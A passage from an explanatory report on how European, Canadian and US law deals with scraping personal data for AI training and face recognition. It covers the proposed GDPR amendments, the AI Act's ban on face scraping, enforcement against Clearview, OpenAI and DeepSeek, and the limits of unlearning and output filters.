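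CommonPool also partly supports Privacy International's fear about what one kind of scraping may lead to. The curators published the coordinates of each detected face so that users could blur it. Anyone can use those coordinates to extract the faces instead, or turn the blurring off.

### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed legislation to settle part of this argument. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would add Article 88c to the GDPR, on legitimate interests in AI development and operation. It would also add Article 9(2)(k), which would create an exception for special category data that appear incidentally in AI training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both.

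In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states explicitly opposed Article 88c. But the negotiating position that the Council agreed on 21 October includes the article, renumbered 88bis, and would also allow some use of sensitive data in training, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

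Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would confirm a practice that many developers already follow but whose legality is disputed. Noyb, one of the groups that complained about Clearview in 2021, believes it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the safeguards in the text only repeat duties companies already have. However, if the final text still refers to Article 6(1)(f), courts could hold that the necessity and balancing tests continue to apply.

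The wording also matters for face search, because the article covers operating AI systems as well as developing them. Clearview's service runs on a machine-learning algorithm, so the company could try to rely on the new rule for its photographs and links. It would still need a separate exception for its facial vectors, and an exception limited to incidental data would not cover them.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations with the Council can begin, and KIberblick expects that in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's political groups still held very different positions in early October. If adopted, the change would not alter the UK GDPR.

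### The AI Act's ban on face scraping

The EU's AI Act distinguishes Clearview's business from other scraping. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that create or expand facial-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV. "Untargeted" means the system gathers as many faces as it can instead of looking for particular people. The ban has no balancing test, and a company cannot avoid it by publishing a better privacy notice.

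The Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, say that it does not cover databases that nobody uses to recognise people, such as face images a developer gathers to train a model that generates pictures of invented people. The guidelines do not bind courts, but this reading follows the Act's wording, which specifically mentions facial-recognition databases. The developer must still comply with the GDPR, so its scraping may still be unlawful. If it later used the same images to build a recognition tool, the exclusion would no longer apply.

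### Consent and free expression in Alberta

A Canadian court has considered whether privacy law restricts too much scraping, an objection that hardly appears in the European cases. Alberta's privacy commissioner had ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in the province and to delete those it held. Clearview challenged the order, and Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench ruled on the challenge in May 2025.

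Alberta's law generally requires consent to collect personal information, with an exception for publicly available information. The regulations gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples of publications covered by the exception, and the commissioner concluded that social media did not count. The judge accepted this as a reasonable reading of the text, but held that the resulting rule violated the freedom of expression guaranteed by Canada's constitution, because the rule required consent even for ordinary search engines, which help people find information and do not raise the same concerns about surveillance. He removed the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so that the exception can cover what people deliberately post online without privacy settings.

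The ruling did little for Clearview, because Alberta's law separately requires a reasonable purpose for collecting personal information, and the judge upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none. An AI developer might do better, since it could copy openly posted material without consent and then argue that model training is a reasonable purpose. A developer in Europe could cite the ruling only by analogy, and needs it less, because legitimate interests can replace consent as a legal basis.

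## What regulators can order and enforce against a foreign developer

Clearview has mostly ignored the European decisions against it. In June 2025, Privacy International knew of no EU order that the company had obeyed. Clearview appealed the British decision, but elsewhere it neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to the security news site CyberInsider. France imposed its second penalty because Clearview had not shown that it complied with the first decision.

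### Why the fines go unpaid

A regulator can usually collect an unpaid fine by having a local court seize the company's money or property. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has never had a contract there, so there is little to seize. US courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, so the regulator is unlikely to collect there either. A deletion order is also hard to enforce, because the company and its managers are out of the regulator's reach.

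Regulators can instead act against the developer's local customers. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the national police for using Clearview. Such a fine discourages police from buying the service, but it doesn't remove Swedes from the database, and police in other countries can still search for them.

Two later efforts target the people who run the company. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could also fine Clearview's managers. Under this theory, directors are liable if they know of a violation and could stop it but don't, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where the data-protection act makes some violations a crime. Clearview's executives could face jail, according to Reuters'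 *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

The public prosecutor decides whether a criminal complaint leads to a prosecution. Even a conviction would have little effect on executives while they stay in the United States. But it could stop them from travelling to Europe, which may matter more to them than a fine the company does not intend to pay.

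### OpenAI's case in Italy

A developer whose product has many local users has more to lose by ignoring a regulator. OpenAI, for example, suspended ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian regulator, known as the Garante, temporarily banned it from processing the data of people there. The ban came on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. A software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed names, email addresses and partial card details.

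The Garante claimed jurisdiction because OpenAI offered ChatGPT to people in Italy. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU at that time, so any national regulator could act, as with Clearview. OpenAI disputed that the GDPR had applied to it from ChatGPT's launch. It also argued that the law did not cover its earlier collection of public data for training.

On 11 April, the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists all nine. Several protected people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected for training. OpenAI had to publish a notice telling them about the training and give them a way to object. It also had to let them correct false statements about themselves in ChatGPT's answers or, where correction was technically impossible, have their data deleted. Other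 conditions covered users' own chats, age checks and a public information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, although it was still researching how to correct what the model said about people. In the meantime, it offered a form and an email address for requests. For the campaign, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them, but the Garante objected that OpenAI had done this without its prior agreement.

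In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before it started, had not properly informed people about how it used their data, had not checked users' ages and had failed to report the data breach. It also penalised OpenAI for how it handled the earlier campaign. It did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain a model.

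OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. A year later, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It did so because OpenAI's corporate structure had changed. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought formal charges, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The judge held that this made the Irish regulator the lead regulator for OpenAI across the EU from that date, and that the Garante should have handed over the case.

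The Garante had sent Ireland the file on breaches it considered ongoing, but kept the file on those it considered finished before February 2024. The judge found no basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision already exists. The opinion says that such situations "mainly" concern continuing breaches, and she reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the breaches just to decide who could investigate them.

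The law firm Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) assumes that the Irish regulator will now take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can. A lead regulator's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when the alleged breaches took place. If the article is right, no regulator can punish what OpenAI did at launch. The 2019 opinion supports the opposite conclusion, since it has the new lead regulator continue the pending case, but the judge did not explain how that would apply to conduct that had already ended.

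The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeal by the Garante was publicly known by early December 2026. The judge expressly declined to say how closely training must be connected to the offer of a chatbot, which leaves that question open for foreign developers.

The ruling would not help Clearview much, because regulators have already issued final decisions against it and opening an office in Dublin now would not transfer those cases to Ireland. But a developer still under investigation has a strong reason to open one quickly.

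OpenAI avoided the fine, but Italy's temporary ban had already led it to change its product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training, all introduced within weeks. The threat of losing a market achieved more than the fine did, perhaps because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy.

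### DeepSeek's case in Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, told the Garante that it was not subject to the GDPR. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked the company what personal data it used. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, as Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) reports. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not intend to.

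The Garante called DeepSeek's reply wholly insufficient in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale*. According to Romano, writing on Diritti Comparati, people who had registered earlier could still log in. That access weakens any argument that the company offers no service to people in Italy. On 30 January, the Garante barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data with immediate effect in its order *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), and kept its investigation open. DeepSeek could challenge the order in an Italian court. The ban was still in place in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described the service as "effectively excluded" from Italy.

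DeepSeek did cooperate with another Italian authority, the competition regulator AGCM, which opened a consumer-protection case in April 2025 over the company's warnings that its chatbot can give false information. On 16 December, the regulator accepted commitments from DeepSeek and closed the case (AGCM, 2025).

The ban shows that a regulator can restrict a foreign chatbot without collecting any money. But it does little for people whose data DeepSeek scraped for training, because it concerns the data of the chatbot's users. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's open models and run them on their own computers, which app stores can't prevent.

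According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. If DeepSeek opened an EU office before they decided their cases, all of them except the new lead regulator would lose jurisdiction under the Tribunale di Roma's reasoning.

### Companies with an office in Ireland

Regulators can reach a developer more easily if it has a local office, but they may still fail to collect the fines they impose. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) repeats Noyb's claim that Ireland collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies. Billions of euros in fines were still under appeal at the time, so the figure partly reflects slow courts.

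The Irish regulator has had more success in stopping training before or soon after it began. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object and some identifying details removed. In August 2024, the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies, however, had European offices and millions of European users. A lab that scrapes the web from abroad can finish training before any regulator knows what it has copied.

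### Deleting people from a face database

If a regulator could force Clearview to delete a person's data, the company could find the records, because each photograph has its own entry and Clearview's own search tool can look for that person's pictures. Austria's regulator ordered the simplest form of this remedy, the erasure of one complainant's data (EDPB, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, 2023). Clearview would also have to block future copies, or its scrapers might collect the same photographs again.

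Deleting the data of everyone in a country is harder. The best test so far comes from Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. In May 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit there by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group. It agreed to try for five years to filter out photographs taken in or uploaded from Illinois, and to let residents block their faces from search results. It also agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. A US court could enforce these promises, which is probably why Clearview accepted the kind of limits it resists in Europe.

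The Illinois filter can miss a photograph of a Chicago resident on holiday in Spain, because the photograph may contain nothing that points to Illinois. The British order is more demanding, since it covers the data of UK residents wherever the pictures were taken. Burt reports that Clearview told the Court of Appeal a deletion order could end its business. Since Clearview cannot tell which faces belong to UK residents, it might have to delete far more than their pictures to be sure of complying. That is a serious practical objection, but the difficulty results from Clearview's decision to collect faces without recording where people live.

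### Removing people from a trained model

A developer can delete a person's data from a training dataset in much the same way, if it still has the dataset. The finished model, by contrast, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time in response to every example. No single parameter holds a person's address, and most affect answers on many subjects. Even so, a model can sometimes repeat an address from its training data.

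Developers have three main ways to deal with this.

| Method | What the developer does | What happens to the personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Removes the data from the training set and trains a new model | The new model never receives the data, provided the developer has found every copy |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the data | Traces may remain, and they are hard to rule out |
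| Output filter | Checks the model's answers and blocks those that contain the data | The data stay in the model |

*Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, published by the UK regulator, the ICO, summarises 28 responses to its 2024 consultation. Developers and industry groups said that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or technically impossible, while civil-society groups wanted developers to retrain unlawful models on lawful data. Retraining for every request would be very expensive. But companies regularly train new models, and could leave out the data of people who have objected by then. The old model would keep the data for as long as it stayed in use.

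Respondents mostly told the ICO about unlearning in theory rather than in current practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested it in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). After unlearning with methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. The tests used news articles and books, so the percentages may differ for scattered personal details, but the results still show why a regulator should not accept unlearning just because the model stops giving the unwanted answer.

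Technology companies prefer output filters, arguing that people should exercise their rights over the application, such as a chatbot, where a developer can quickly block a false or private statement without changing the model. Privacy International objected in July 2024 that filters are unreliable. Other critics told the ICO that users can easily get past them with carefully worded prompts. The ICO agreed that filters may not be enough, since they do not remove the data. It said developers need a way to answer requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. Without effective tools for this, their processing may be unlawful.

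If a chatbot falsely describes someone as a criminal, filtering out that answer today may matter more to that person than a corrected model next year. But a filter on the developer's chatbot doesn't affect copies of the model that run elsewhere, and anyone who operates an open model can leave the filter out.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The case for deleting or retraining a model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg data-protection regulator argued that large language models do not. These models break text into fragments called tokens, and their parameters record statistical relationships between tokens, which the regulator did not consider information about an identifiable person. On this view, people can demand access to or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the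 model. A developer may be liable for training a model unlawfully, but another company can still lawfully use the model.

In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority ordered Clearview to delete the mathematical code it had computed from one complainant's face. This order is consistent with the authority's different treatment of model parameters, because the code belongs to one face, while a model's parameters have no such link to one person.

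The EDPB took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024, which said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about people directly from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to reveal data about the people in its training set, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

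The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better than Hamburg's. Researchers have extracted personal information from ChatGPT, so storing text as tokens and parameters does not by itself prevent a model from revealing personal information. Hamburg's argument is stronger for a model that resists such attacks, and the EDPB would also let that model count as anonymous. But the developer would have to document its tests rather than rely on a general claim about how language models work.

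The opinion distinguishes three situations after unlawful training. If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, regulators must assess how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses the model, that company should have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking for a regulator's or court's finding against it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users later enter into the system.

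A regulator may fine the developer for the training in all three situations. It may also order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the remedy is proportionate. Ordering a model's deletion is realistic in some cases. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. Ordering the deletion of a model behind a chatbot that millions of people use would be harder to justify, especially if a filter or the next round of training could solve most of the problem.

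An order against a foreign lab may be as hard to enforce as the orders against Clearview, but the duty to check a model's origins applies to companies that the regulator can enforce against. A bank in Frankfurt that builds a service on a foreign model, for example, has an office and assets in the EU. If a regulator has found that the lab trained the model unlawfully, the bank must justify using it.
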